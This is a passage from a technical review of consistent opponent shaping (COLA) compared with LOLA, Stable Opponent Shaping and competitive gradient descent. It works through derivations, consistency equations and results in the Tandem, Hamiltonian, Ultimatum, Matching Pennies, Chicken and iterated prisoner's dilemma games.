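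In Ultimatum, COLA's similarity to LOLA, second-order LOLA and fourth-order LOLA is at least 0.95 at every rate. In Matching Pennies, it rounds to 1.00 at rates of 1 and below, but at $\alpha=10$ it drops to 0.90 for LOLA, 0.84 for second order and 0.74 for fourth order. The drop is larger in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.97 for all three at $\alpha=0.03$ to 0.73, 0.63 and 0.46 (an angle of about 63 degrees) at $\alpha=1$. The similarity falls as the order rises because the hierarchy is moving further from any consistent update. In Chicken, however, LOLA is the least similar at $\alpha=1$, at 0.39, while both higher orders score 0.57.

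Similarity and consistency can disagree, in either direction. In the Balduzzi game, LOLA's similarity to COLA is 1.00 at every rate, even at $\alpha=0.9$, where LOLA's consistency loss is about two million. The recursion derived earlier for this family of games shows that the LOLA update is exactly $1+2\alpha^2q^2$ times the consistent one, where $q$ is the strength of the rotation. The LOLA update therefore always points in the right direction, but at $\alpha=0.9$ the step is 163 times too long. Third-order LOLA has a similarity of −1.00 at the same rate because it points in exactly the opposite direction.

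Chicken at $\alpha=0.01$ shows the reverse. Fourth-order LOLA is almost perfectly consistent there and COLA's loss is tiny, yet the cosine similarity of their updates is only 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Cosine similarity gives every point equal weight, including those where both players are almost certain to choose a particular action and the correct step is close to zero. A small error can greatly change the direction of such a step while adding almost nothing to the loss. The same effect probably contributes to the 0.97 in the prisoner's dilemma.

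### Which solution the networks find

Although the Tandem game has several consistent pairs, Willi and colleagues found that separate training runs gave nearly the same updates. Over five runs, the average similarity between runs was:

| Game | α | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 10 | 0.97 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Tandem | 1 | 0.98 |
| Tandem | 0.1 | 1.00 |

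For the prisoner's dilemma, the evidence is indirect. Ten runs had almost the same similarity to LOLA, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less, from which the paper infers that the runs resemble one another. This doesn't follow when the similarity to LOLA is low. Two updates that are each 43 degrees from LOLA's, as at $\alpha=1$, could be up to 86 degrees apart.

The paper doesn't say which of the Tandem solutions the networks found, but the published similarities settle it for most rates. Both riders' updates are equal under LOLA and under either symmetric linear solution, so the cosine at any point is 1 if the updates have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The average is then a matter of counting points. For the solution with the plus sign, the one that the hierarchy approaches at low rates, the predictions are:

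| α | LOLA, predicted / published | Third order, predicted / published | Sixth order, predicted / published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.04 / 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ and $0.3$, the match is as close as rounding and sampling allow. The minus sign would make the similarity to LOLA slightly negative at $\alpha=0.1$ and about −0.75 at $\alpha=1$. COLA therefore seems to find the plus-sign solution even at $\alpha=1$, where the hierarchy does not reach it. The shortfall from 1.00 to 0.94 is unexplained.

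Why that one? A simplified calculation suggests that the starting point decides it. Suppose both riders share one linear update, and let $u$ again be the share of a push that a rider expects to remain. Consistency requires $2\alpha u^2+u-1=0$. At $\alpha=1$, the hierarchy jumps from $u=1$ to $u=-1$ and stays there. Gradient descent instead makes small changes that reduce

$$(2\alpha u^2+u-1)^2.$$

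This curve has two minima, one at each solution, separated by a local maximum at $u=-1/(4\alpha)$. A network with small starting weights outputs updates close to zero, so each rider cancels almost none of the other's push and training begins near $u=1$. Training then descends to the plus-sign solution at every positive rate, without crossing the maximum.

The real training problem also has two separate networks and constant terms, so this argument explains the tendency but doesn't prove it. It still accounts for both parts of COLA's result in the Tandem game. The hierarchy reaches a solution only if its steps shrink as they approach it, whereas gradient descent on the squared gap converges to a solution whenever it starts in that solution's basin of attraction.

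The network's shape further limits which solutions it can learn. Eight ReLU units can produce only straight pieces joined at kinks, so the network can only approximate the infinitely many curved solutions at $\alpha=1$. It could represent some kinked solutions exactly. The plus-sign and minus-sign solutions cross where $x+y=-2\alpha$. The expected sum is zero there, which removes the slope from the equation, so an update that switches from one solution to the other along that line is also consistent. At $\alpha=0.1$ the line runs through the middle of the training region, but the similarities at that rate give no sign that any run found such an update.

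At $\alpha=0.5$, the runs' similarity to LOLA has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.01 at $\alpha=0.3$. Poor training probably isn't the cause, because all ten runs reached losses of about $2\times10^{-14}$, which makes them consistent to within rounding error. More likely, the runs found different solutions. The lopsided pair $f_1=1$, $f_2=-(x+y)$ is also consistent at this rate. If two of the ten runs had ended there, the average similarity would be 0.89 to LOLA and 0.10 to sixth-order LOLA, close to the published 0.88 and 0.08. The published averages can't confirm this, and the table of agreement between runs doesn't include $\alpha=0.5$.

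Agreement between runs is best treated as specific to these small networks until someone tests more games and more starting weights. Larger starting weights could put training on the other side of the ridge, and two players trained separately would then not be guaranteed to match.

### Code and attempts to scale the method

The *Accompanying repository for COLA* contains a single notebook that runs COLA and the competing algorithms on these games and plots the consistency losses. No independent replication or version for larger problems seems to have appeared by December 2026. Willi and colleagues named deep reinforcement learning, generative adversarial networks and games with more than two players as future work.

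The most obvious obstacle is the size of COLA's update networks. Each one takes every parameter of both players as input and outputs a change for every parameter of one player. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is ten inputs and five outputs. If each player were itself a neural network with a million weights, each update network would need two million inputs and a million outputs, and the training region would have two million dimensions. Cooijmans and colleagues describe COLA's approach as generally applicable to equations of this kind, but their own network outputs a single number, whose gradient gives the update.

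Sampling would be another difficulty, because all of COLA's published targets come from exact formulas for the players' losses, and larger games would require estimates from play. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* counts COLA among the refinements that keep LOLA's main limitations, including noisy higher-order derivatives, the assumption that the opponent's learning rule is known, and looking only one step ahead. COLA limits the order of the derivatives, but even second derivatives are hard to estimate well from samples.

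Later researchers have mostly cited COLA without running it. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could reproduce the published results of existing shaping methods, excluded two that failed, and then held tournaments in five games. They did not try COLA, although their survey describes it as a learned update function for games. Their own method also learns an update rule with a neural network, but it trains the rule to earn a high return against a mix of opponents rather than to satisfy a consistency equation. At deployment the rule uses only the player's own payoffs and record of play, so it doesn't need the opponent's parameters or loss function.

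## What consistency changes about where learning stops

If inaccurate forecasts cause LOLA's bad outcomes, an accurate forecast should remove them. The clearest of these outcomes is that LOLA players can leave a stable fixed point even when staying would be better for both.

### Arrogance and its suspected cause

In the Tandem game, the Taylor LOLA update of each rider is

$$-2\alpha\big[(1-4\alpha)(x+y)-(1-2\alpha)\big],$$

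which is zero only when

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

Letcher and colleagues derived this resting point to show that LOLA can settle at a point that is not a fixed point of the game. At $\alpha=0.1$ the riders stop at $x+y=4/3$, past the line $x+y=1$. Their average loss, $(x+y)^2-(x+y)$, is 4/9 there, compared with 0 on the line. Across 300 training runs at this rate, the measured losses also settled at 4/9.

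The paper calls this behaviour *arrogant*. Each rider pushes forward expecting the other to fall back, and neither does. (The paper also says that the resting point lies beyond 1 for every positive $\alpha$. That is true only below 1/4, but at higher rates the riders move away from the resting point, so the claim holds wherever Taylor LOLA converges.)

Letcher's thesis attributes LOLA's failure to settle at stable fixed points to two false assumptions, that the opponent is naive and that it responds immediately. The thesis tested the first assumption by running second-order LOLA in the *humility game*, a close relative of the Tandem game with losses $(x+y)^2/2-10x$ and $(x+y)^2/2-10y$. The symmetric stable fixed point is $x=y=5$. At $\alpha=0.05$, LOLA players settle at 5.28 and second-order players at 5.23.

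That was a small improvement. Second-order players still misjudge each other, but a fully accurate forecast would not have done better. Taking the Taylor recursion to its limit in this game gives $x+y=10(1+2\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$, or $x=y\approx5.24$, which is slightly farther from 5 than the second-order result.

Leaving a stable fixed point can benefit both players. Letcher adds a term to each loss of the Hamiltonian game, giving $L^1=xy-y$ and $L^2=-xy+x$. The origin is still a stable fixed point, with both losses at zero. LOLA players leave it, and at $\alpha=0.1$ they settle where the losses are about −0.124 and −0.068, so both gain. (The thesis has an error in the coordinates of this point, but its conclusion is right.) Solving the consistency equations for the same game gives losses of −0.116 and −0.078, so consistent players also leave the origin and gain.

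### Why a correct forecast does not keep players at a fixed point

In 2022, Willi and colleagues refuted the hypothesis that consistency preserves stable fixed points, using a counterexample from the Tandem game. At $\alpha=1$, one of the game's two linear consistent solutions is $f_1=f_2=-2(x+y+1)$. This equals −4 on the line $x+y=1$, where the stable fixed points lie, so both riders leave every stable fixed point even though each predicts the other perfectly.

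The second step covers every rate: no linear consistent solution preserves more than one of the game's stable fixed points. Suppose one did. A linear function that is zero at two points of the line $x+y=1$ is zero on all of it, so the updates must be

$$f_1=a(x+y-1),\qquad f_2=a'(x+y-1).$$

Substituting $f_2$ into the first consistency equation gives

$$a(x+y-1)=-2\alpha\Big[(1+a')\big((1+a')(x+y)-a'\big)-1\Big].$$

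The terms in $x$ require $a=-2\alpha(1+a')^2$, and the constants require $a=-2\alpha(1+a'+a'^2)$. Both can hold only if $a'=0$. By symmetry, the second equation requires $a=0$, but with $a'=0$ the first gives $a=-2\alpha$, a contradiction.

The reason is more general than the algebra suggests. Take any game and suppose that both updates are zero at a fixed point. Player 1's own gradient is also zero there, so the first consistency equation reduces to

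$$(\nabla_1f_2)^\top\,\nabla_2L^1=0.$$

The left-hand side is LOLA's shaping term with the naive response replaced by the true one. A better forecast changes the size of the response but need not make the product zero. The product is zero if player 2's parameters have no first-order effect on player 1's loss, or if player 2's step doesn't respond to player 1 in any direction that affects that loss.

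In two-player zero-sum games and fully cooperative games, $\nabla_2L^1$ equals $\nabla_2L^2$ up to sign, so it is zero at every fixed point and the conflict never arises. Arrogance is therefore limited to games with mixed motives. Letcher proved that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in zero-sum and fully cooperative games, assuming, as all these theorems do, that $H$ is invertible there.

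In the Tandem game, the condition gives a slightly stronger result than the published one. On the line, $\nabla_2L^1=2$, so a linear pair that preserves any point there must have $\partial f_2/\partial x=0$ and $\partial f_1/\partial y=0$. The consistency equations then require $\alpha=1/2$, $f_1=c-x$ and $f_2=1-c-y$. This is the pair found earlier that jumps straight to $(c,1-c)$, and it preserves that point because neither rider's step depends on the other. At every other rate, no linear consistent pair preserves any of the stable fixed points.

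The proposition does not cover non-linear solutions. The earlier equation for a function $f$ of $s=x+y$ that both riders share is $f=-2\alpha\big[(1+f')(s+f)-1\big]$. Setting $f(1)=0$ gives $f'(1)=0$, with no contradiction. Because $s+f$ is not zero at that point, the standard existence theorem for differential equations gives a solution at least near $s=1$. So there are non-linear updates that are consistent near the line $x+y=1$ and leave every point on it fixed.

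They have two defects. First, as $s$ decreases from 1, the solution reaches a point where $s+f=0$ and its slope becomes infinite (at $s\approx0.52$ when $\alpha=1$), so it can't cover all parameters as the definition requires. Second, differentiating the equation once more gives $f''(1)=-1$, so $f\approx-\tfrac12(s-1)^2$ near the line, which is negative on both sides. Riders slightly above the line therefore drift back to it, but riders slightly below drift away. I don't know whether a more complicated pair, with a different function for each rider, could preserve the line and be defined everywhere.

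The second possible cause of LOLA's arrogance in Letcher's thesis, the assumption that the opponent responds immediately, now seems more likely. Competitive gradient descent drops that assumption and stops exactly at the fixed points, but it also loses shaping, which is LOLA's main strength.

The thesis includes an intermediate case, "soft" second-order players, who expect a LOLA opponent but don't differentiate through its step. In the humility game they come to rest at $x+y\approx9.97$, just short of the line, with an average loss of about −0.13. Both players do better than at the stable fixed point, even though their forecasts are wrong.

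### How much overshoot remains in the Tandem game

Where do consistent riders stop? Set both updates to zero in the first consistency equation, this time without assuming a fixed point of the game:

$$\nabla_1L^1+(\nabla_1f_2)^\top\nabla_2L^1=0.$$

For the symmetric linear solutions, $\nabla_1f_2=u-1$, where $u$ is again the share of a push that a rider expects to remain. The condition becomes $2(s-1)+2(u-1)s=0$, so the riders rest at

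$$x+y=\frac1u,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{1+8\alpha}-1}{4\alpha}.$$

This $u$ satisfies $2\alpha u^2+u-1=0$. Dividing by $u^2$ shows that the average loss, $(x+y)^2-(x+y)$, is exactly $2\alpha$.

Economists would recognize the resting condition as that of a conjectural variations equilibrium. Calderone and colleagues define this equilibrium with the same first-order condition, but with the rival's conjectured reaction in place of $\nabla_1f_2$. At such an equilibrium, no player believes it would gain by deviating, which is a different requirement from Nash's. Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, in *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, likewise find that learners who anticipate one another's reactions lead to an alternative equilibrium concept. It is therefore unsurprising that shapers with correct forecasts stop somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. In LOLA, though, the reaction that justifies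 the resting point never occurs, because no player moves once they are there.

At $\alpha=0.1$ the methods discussed so far compare as follows:

| Rule | Resting value of x+y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead, competitive gradient descent | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA without anticipation, as in 2018 | 1.25 | 0.313 |
| Taylor LOLA | 1.333 | 0.444 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.3125 | 0.410 |
| Exact LOLA, second order | 1.122 | 0.137 |
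| Exact LOLA, third order | 1.190 | 0.225 |
| Exact consistent solution | 1.171 | 0.200 |
| Taylor-consistent solution | 1.167 | 0.194 |

Consistency roughly halves exact LOLA's average loss, but second-order LOLA reduces it further, even though its forecast is less accurate. The overshoot depends on how far each rider expects the other to give way. First-order riders expect the most, followed by third-order, consistent and second-order riders, and their resting points follow the same order. LOLA overshoots more than a consistent player because the naive model overestimates the other player's response. In a game where the model underestimated that response, an accurate forecast could increase the overshoot.

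The benefit of consistency depends heavily on the rate:

| α | Exact LOLA rests at | Average loss | Consistent solution rests at | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.021 | 0.021 | 1.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.3125 | 0.41 | 1.171 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.11 | 2.3 | 1.31 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 420 | 1.52 | 0.8 |
| 1 | diverges | – | 2 | 2 |

For small $\alpha$, both rules overshoot by about $2\alpha$ and differ only in terms of order $\alpha^2$ and above. Accurate prediction therefore barely reduces arrogance at low rates. At higher rates it prevents extreme cases, such as $\alpha=0.4$, where a LOLA rider expects the other to cancel 80% of every push.

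The consistent riders converge at every positive rate $\alpha$, because each step multiplies the difference between $x+y$ and its resting value by $2u-1$, and $u$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the multiplier is zero, so they reach the resting value in one step. The resting value increases with $\alpha$, roughly as $\sqrt{2\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is large.

With the other root of the quadratic, $u$ is negative and the multiplier is below −1, so the riders swing back and forth with growing steps. At $\alpha=1$ the distance triples each time. Both solutions are equally consistent, but only the first is useful as a learning rule.

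Experiments by Willi and colleagues match this account. COLA and eighth-order LOLA ended at similar points, away from the stable fixed points, and COLA still converged at $\alpha=0.8$. Competitive gradient descent also tolerated high rates, and it reaches the line of stable fixed points, so it is the better method for the Tandem game.

### A gain in stability in the Hamiltonian game

"Overshooting" can mean that shaping pushes players off a fixed point, or that their steps are too long for them ever to reach it. Only the second can happen in the Hamiltonian game, $L^1=xy$ and $L^2=-xy$. The game is zero-sum, so shaping doesn't push players off the origin.

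To find the linear consistent solutions, let $f_1=ax+by+c$. The second consistency equation then gives

$$f_2=\alpha\big[(1+a)x+2by+c\big],$$

and substituting this into the first gives

$$f_1=-2\alpha^2(1+a)x-\alpha(1+2\alpha b)y-\alpha^2c.$$

Matching coefficients leaves one possibility, with $c=0$:

$$f_1=-\frac{\alpha(y+2\alpha x)}{1+2\alpha^2},\qquad f_2=\frac{\alpha(x-2\alpha y)}{1+2\alpha^2}.$$

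Adding these steps to the current position simplifies nicely:

$$(x,y)\;\to\;\frac{(x-\alpha y,\;y+\alpha x)}{1+2\alpha^2}.$$

The numerator is exactly where naive learners would land. Consistent players end up at that point pulled in towards the origin by a factor of $1+2\alpha^2$. The naive step multiplies squared distance from the origin by $1+\alpha^2$, so the consistent step multiplies it by

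$$\frac{1+\alpha^2}{(1+2\alpha^2)^2}.$$

Willi and colleagues proved that this is below 1 for every positive $\alpha$ and falls as $\alpha$ rises. Players therefore converge from any starting point, and they converge faster when $\alpha$ is larger.

LOLA's update points in the same direction but is $1+2\alpha^2$ times as long. Its factor is $(1-2\alpha^2)^2+\alpha^2=1-3\alpha^2+4\alpha^4$, which exceeds 1 when $\alpha>\sqrt3/2\approx0.87$.

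| Factor for squared distance | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1.010 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 5 |
| LookAhead | 0.990 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 13 |
| LOLA | 0.970 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 53 |
| Competitive gradient descent | 0.990 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Consistent solution | 0.971 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Below a rate of about 0.62, LOLA is marginally faster than the consistent solution because its longer steps do no harm yet. Above that rate, its false forecast becomes harmful. Each LOLA player reacts in full to the step a naive learner would take, but the real opponent is also correcting, and the two corrections together carry the players past the origin.

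In this two-parameter zero-sum game, consistency also improves on competitive gradient descent, because shaping helps damp the rotation. One such game is weak evidence for a general advantage, and the proof covers only linear solutions. Still, the example shows that an accurate forecast can help by keeping the step the right size.

### Stable Opponent Shaping, the opposite remedy

Letcher and colleagues had repaired the fixed points by another route, which leaves the forecast alone. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping, adjusts the strength of the shaping term at each step. Write $\xi_0$ for the LookAhead direction (own gradient plus anticipation) and $\sigma$ for LOLA's shaping part. The players move by

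$$-\alpha(\xi_0+p\,\sigma),\qquad 0\le p\le1,$$

so $p=0$ is LookAhead and $p=1$ is Taylor LOLA. A fixed positive $p$ would still push players off fixed points, so the method chooses $p$ afresh each time as the smaller of two numbers:

- $p_1$ is 1 unless shaping works against LookAhead, that is, unless $\xi_0\cdot\sigma<0$. In that case $p_1$ is the smaller of 1 and $a\|\xi_0\|^2/|\xi_0\cdot\sigma|$, for some constant $a$ between 0 and 1.
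- $p_2$ is 1 unless the players' stacked gradient $\xi$ is shorter than a constant $b$, also between 0 and 1. In that case $p_2=\|\xi\|^2$.

The first rule keeps the combined direction within 90 degrees of LookAhead's, so the two parts can't cancel and the players can't stop at a point like LOLA's. The second makes shaping fade quickly near a fixed point, as the proof of local convergence requires.

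With $\alpha=0.1$, Taylor LOLA gets stuck at $x+y=4/3$ because each rider's $\xi_0$ of 0.533 and $\sigma$ of −0.533 cancel. With $a=b=0.5$, as in the published experiment, the first rule sets $p=0.5$ at this point, so each rider moves back by 0.027. The riders then continue to the line, and the average loss in the experiment went to 0.

The paper proves that, for a small enough learning rate, the method converges only to fixed points, converges to nearby stable fixed points where $H$ is invertible, and almost surely avoids *strict saddles*, which are fixed points where $H$ has an eigenvalue with negative real part. The Tandem game's $H$ is not invertible, so the result about stable fixed points doesn't apply there. The method still converges in that game because, near the line, the damped shaping part shrinks like $(x+y-1)^2$, while the LookAhead part shrinks only like $x+y-1$.

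The damping does little harm to performance where shaping is useful. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the method learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA, with almost identical losses. It also trained a generative adversarial network to cover every cluster of a Gaussian mixture, which naive learning failed to do.

In the Hamiltonian game, the shaping and LookAhead directions are compatible, so the first rule never reduces $p$. Stable Opponent Shaping is therefore identical to LOLA anywhere further than $b$ from the origin, and it also diverges there at step sizes above 0.87. Players who start close enough to the origin get a small $p$ and can converge at step sizes up to 1. Willi and colleagues proved that no choice of $p$ gives convergence above 1, because each step then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by at least $1-\alpha^2+\alpha^4$, which is greater than 1.

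The two remedies fix different faults. Stable Opponent Shaping brings players to the game's fixed points by weakening shaping, but its players still mistake each other for naive learners. Consistency corrects that mistake and lets players take larger steps, but it leaves shaping at full strength where shaping does harm. One could put a factor $p$ in front of the shaping term inside the consistency equations, though Willi and colleagues didn't try this. To first order, it would give competitive gradient descent at $p=0$ and the Taylor consistency condition at $p=1$.

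Neither remedy gives players a way to choose between fixed points. Stag Hunt has a good and a bad equilibrium, and Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* that players using Stable Opponent Shaping tend to settle on the bad one, as LOLA players do. They keep the algorithm, although they call its corrections ad hoc, and change the losses so that each player minimizes its own loss plus an adjustable multiple of the other's.

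## Games in which consistency changes the outcome

Ultimatum, Matching Pennies, Chicken and the iterated prisoner's dilemma are the four games whose parameters are log-odds. Their players choose between named actions, so the outcomes are easier to judge than a point on a line where the parameters settle.

Comparing COLA with exact LOLA at the same learning rate can show what consistency does, because both rules shape the opponent and differ only in how they forecast its update. Running COLA at different rates doesn't isolate that effect, since $\alpha$ is both the look-ahead rate and the real learning rate here, and changing it changes both. Stable Opponent Shaping also weakens the shaping, and competitive gradient descent removes it, so a difference between COLA and either of them could come from the change in shaping.

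### Ultimatum

The Ultimatum test comes from Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. Player 1 has \$10 and offers either an even split or \$8 for itself and \$2 for player 2. Player 2 always accepts the even split but may reject the other, which leaves both with nothing. If $p$ is the probability of a fair offer and $q$ the probability of accepting an unfair one, the expected payoffs are

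$$V_1=5p+8(1-p)q,\qquad V_2=5p+2(1-p)q,$$

and the naive steps are

$$\Delta\theta_1=\alpha\,p(1-p)(5-8q),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=2\alpha\,(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

As Hutter points out, player 1 moves towards fairness only while $q<5/8$, and player 2's step always increases $q$, since \$2 is better than nothing. With small steps, naive learners can't settle on the fair split, because $q$ keeps rising until it passes 5/8, after which player 1 shifts to unfair offers.

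A player 2 that shapes has a reason to refuse, because refusals push player 1 towards fairness. Its exact LOLA step is

$$\alpha\,q(1-q)(1-p')\big[2-8\alpha\,p(1-p)\,p'(5-2q)\big],$$

where $p'$ is the probability of a fair offer after player 1's anticipated step. The 2 in the bracket is the pull of the two dollars, and the other term is the gain from shaping. To keep acceptance from rising past 5/8, the bracket must be negative when $q=5/8$. Player 1's naive step is zero there, so $p'=p$ and the condition becomes

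$$15\,\alpha\,p^2(1-p)>1.$$

Since $p^2(1-p)$ is never more than 4/27, a LOLA player 2 can't maintain that position when the rate $\alpha$ is below 0.45. At $\alpha=1.1$, it can do so if player 1 makes fair offers between 29% and 93% of the time. At $\alpha=5$, the range widens to between 12% and 99%.

The experiments fit this. At $\alpha=0.2$, every method, including COLA, ended at the unfair split. At high $\alpha$, Willi and colleagues report that only COLA consistently reached the fair split. Fourth-order LOLA did not reach it reliably at $\alpha=5$.

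The condition explains why a high rate is necessary, but LOLA had the same rate and did worse. The first steps from an even start, $p=q=1/2$, suggest a reason. These are worked out here for $\alpha=1.1$:

| Rule | Player 1, towards fair offers | Player 2, towards accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Exact LOLA | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Exact LOLA, second order | +0.41 | −0.29 |

Player 1 also shapes player 2, but in the opposite direction, because the more unfair offers it makes, the more player 2 gains from accepting them. A LOLA player 1 forecasts that acceptance will rise by 0.28, but a LOLA player 2 lowers it by 0.36. If player 1 forecasts that drop instead, it moves toward fairness at once. The LOLA player 1 does so only a step later (+0.17), after acceptance has already dropped. This example covers one starting point and one extra order, so it doesn't prove that a consistent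 pair always ends up fair, but it shows that a better forecast can reverse a player's direction with the rate held fixed.

The other two methods fail for different reasons. Competitive gradient descent has no shaping term, and below a learning rate of 1.35 its player 2 always raises acceptance. For Stable Opponent Shaping, Hutter argues that player 2's step must have the same sign as its LookAhead step, which is positive. His argument holds for his version, where each player computes its own damping factor. The original method uses one factor for both players and constrains only their combined direction, so its player 2 could sometimes lower acceptance.

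Willi and colleagues count the fair split as a better learning outcome, but both splits total \$10, so player 2's extra \$3 comes from player 1.

### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time, and both then average zero. Since the game is zero-sum, a better learning rule can't raise the total payoff and can only bring the players to the equilibrium and keep them there.

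Willi and colleagues found that at $\alpha=10$, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping mostly failed to converge, and higher-order LOLA either failed to converge or diverged. COLA did converge, and faster than at low values of $\alpha$.

Most of this follows from the Hamiltonian game. Near the equilibrium, a probability of heads differs from 1/2 by about a quarter of the log-odds, which makes player 1's payoff roughly $\theta_1\theta_2/4$. Up to a change of sign, that is the Hamiltonian game with the rate divided by four, so a rate of 10 here acts like 2.5 there. The earlier formulas then give the factor by which each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium:

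| Rule at α = 10 | Factor per step near equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Naive learning | 2.7 |
| LOLA | 11.8 |
| Fourth-order LOLA | 390 |
| Competitive gradient descent | 0.37 |
| Consistent solution | 0.20 |

Further out, the probabilities flatten and the steps shrink, so players pushed outwards may wander instead of diverging. The same conversion predicts that the orders of LOLA stop converging above a rate of about 2.8. This fits the published consistency losses, which indicate a threshold between 1 and 5.

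Willi and colleagues also plotted each rule's consistency against how much the losses varied from step to step. They included two versions of COLA, one trained for much longer. The losses tended to vary less under more consistent rules. Comparing the two COLA versions is a cleaner test of this than comparing the orders of LOLA, which differ in step length as well as consistency, and overlong steps alone would make the losses jump around.

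LOLA's failure here depends on its large steps as well as its forecast. If LOLA players keep the look-ahead rate of 10 but learn at a real rate below about 1.5, the same algebra gives convergence near the equilibrium. So a far look-ahead with a false forecast is harmless in this game if the steps are short enough. Consistency removes the need to shorten them, which is useful, but I wouldn't call it a different outcome. Competitive gradient descent should converge at this rate too, without consistency or shaping.

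### Chicken

Two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If drivers 1 and 2 go straight with probabilities $a$ and $b$, driver 1's expected payoff is $a-b-100ab$, so a naive learner raises its probability of going straight only if the other driver goes straight less than 1% of the time.

Willi and colleagues found that at a high look-ahead rate (0.5 in the experiment), Taylor LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping crash, while COLA, higher-order LOLA, competitive gradient descent and exact LOLA all swerve. They note in a footnote that this was their only game in which exact and Taylor LOLA behaved differently.

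The Taylor LOLA step, in log-odds of going straight, simplifies to

$$\alpha\,a(1-a)\big[1-100b+20000\,\alpha\,a\,b^2(1-b)^2\big].$$

From a level start, $a=b=1/2$, the bracket is $-49+625\alpha$. It is negative at 0.04, the lower of the two rates tested, so both players begin to swerve. Above 0.078 it is positive. At $\alpha=0.5$ the rules give these first steps:

| Rule | First step towards going straight |
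|---|---|
| Naive learning | −6.1 |
| Competitive gradient descent | −1.5 |
| Exact LOLA | +0.27 |
| LookAhead | +13 |
| Taylor LOLA, Stable Opponent Shaping | +33 |

After a step of 33 in log-odds, each player swerves with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the gradients there are too small for learning to raise it again.

Taylor LOLA moves towards the crash because it forecasts a negative probability. Each player expects the other to take the naive step of −6.1, which would cut the other's probability of going straight from 50% to about 0.2%, but the first-order approximation extends a straight line to −103%. This negative value turns the penalty of 100 into a reward. Stable Opponent Shaping makes the same move, because its safeguard compares the shaping term with the LookAhead step, and here both point towards the crash.

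Exact LOLA's probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. Its first step from a level start is also slightly towards going straight, so the formula alone doesn't show that it will end up swerving. But the step is small enough for later steps to correct.

Taylor LOLA crashes here because it combines a first-order approximation with a naive forecast of the opponent, and repairing either one is enough to prevent the crash. Exact LOLA removes the approximation and avoids the crash with the same naive forecast, so consistency isn't required. Competitive gradient descent also uses a first-order approximation, but it backs off from the level start because each player's forecast accounts for the other's response. Each player therefore expects the other to yield by 1.5 instead of 6.1.

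Hutter had already found the same pattern in another version of Chicken, with a crash worth −30 and mutual swerving worth 30. His players could predict each other's choice before acting, and he varied the look-ahead rate while holding the real learning rate at 1. At a high look-ahead rate, both LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping crashed when they used first-order approximations, but their exact versions did not. At intermediate rates, exact LOLA players most often both swerved, while exact Stable Opponent Shaping stayed close to the naive result, in which one player swerves and the other goes straight.

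Repeated Chicken is a harder case for LOLA. Cooijmans and colleagues report that LOLA averaged 0.38 against a naive learner but −1.64 against itself, with a standard error of 0.37. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) also found that it did badly in self-play. LOLA's false forecast of its opponent's learning may be part of the reason, but nobody seems to have tested COLA on this game.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

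The payoffs and the five parameters per player are those of the 2018 experiments. The discount factor is 0.96, so each round counts 4% less than the one before. Willi and colleagues report the following outcomes:

| Rule | α = 0.03 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact LOLA, Taylor LOLA, Stable Opponent Shaping | mutual defection | tit-for-tat |
| Higher-order LOLA | mutual defection | diverges |
| Competitive gradient descent | mutual defection | mutual defection |
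| COLA | mutual defection | close to the best total payoff, noisy policy |

In the introduction, Willi and colleagues write that COLA, unlike LOLA, "does not find tit-for-tat". In the results section, they call COLA's policy "qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat", though noisier, and in their conference slides they call it similar to tit-for-tat without the qualification. These descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the exact strategy and the others to its general shape.

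We can't tell from the total payoff which policy is closer to tit-for-tat, because two players who cooperate unconditionally also get the best total, even though either would be easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat is valuable because of how it responds to defection, which rarely happens once both players cooperate. Pairing a trained COLA policy with a defector would directly test its response.

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 1 changes the outcome far more than consistency does. It takes LOLA from defection to tit-for-tat, even though LOLA still predicts its opponent's learning incorrectly. At the lower rate, shaping has about a thirty-third of the weight, relative to a player's own gradient, that it has at the higher rate.

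Even that comparison changes both the real step length and the look-ahead. Hutter separated the two effects in an ordinary iterated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.99. He fixed the real learning rate at 1 and tried look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs at each. For both LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping, mutual cooperation became the most likely outcome at look-ahead rates of roughly 1 to 10. Since neither method has a consistent forecast and the real rate never changed, the longer look-ahead must have produced the cooperation.

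(These rates aren't directly comparable between papers. Cooijmans and colleagues note that averaging payoffs over rounds instead of adding them up requires a rate 25 times higher at a discount factor of 0.96. Hutter averaged.)

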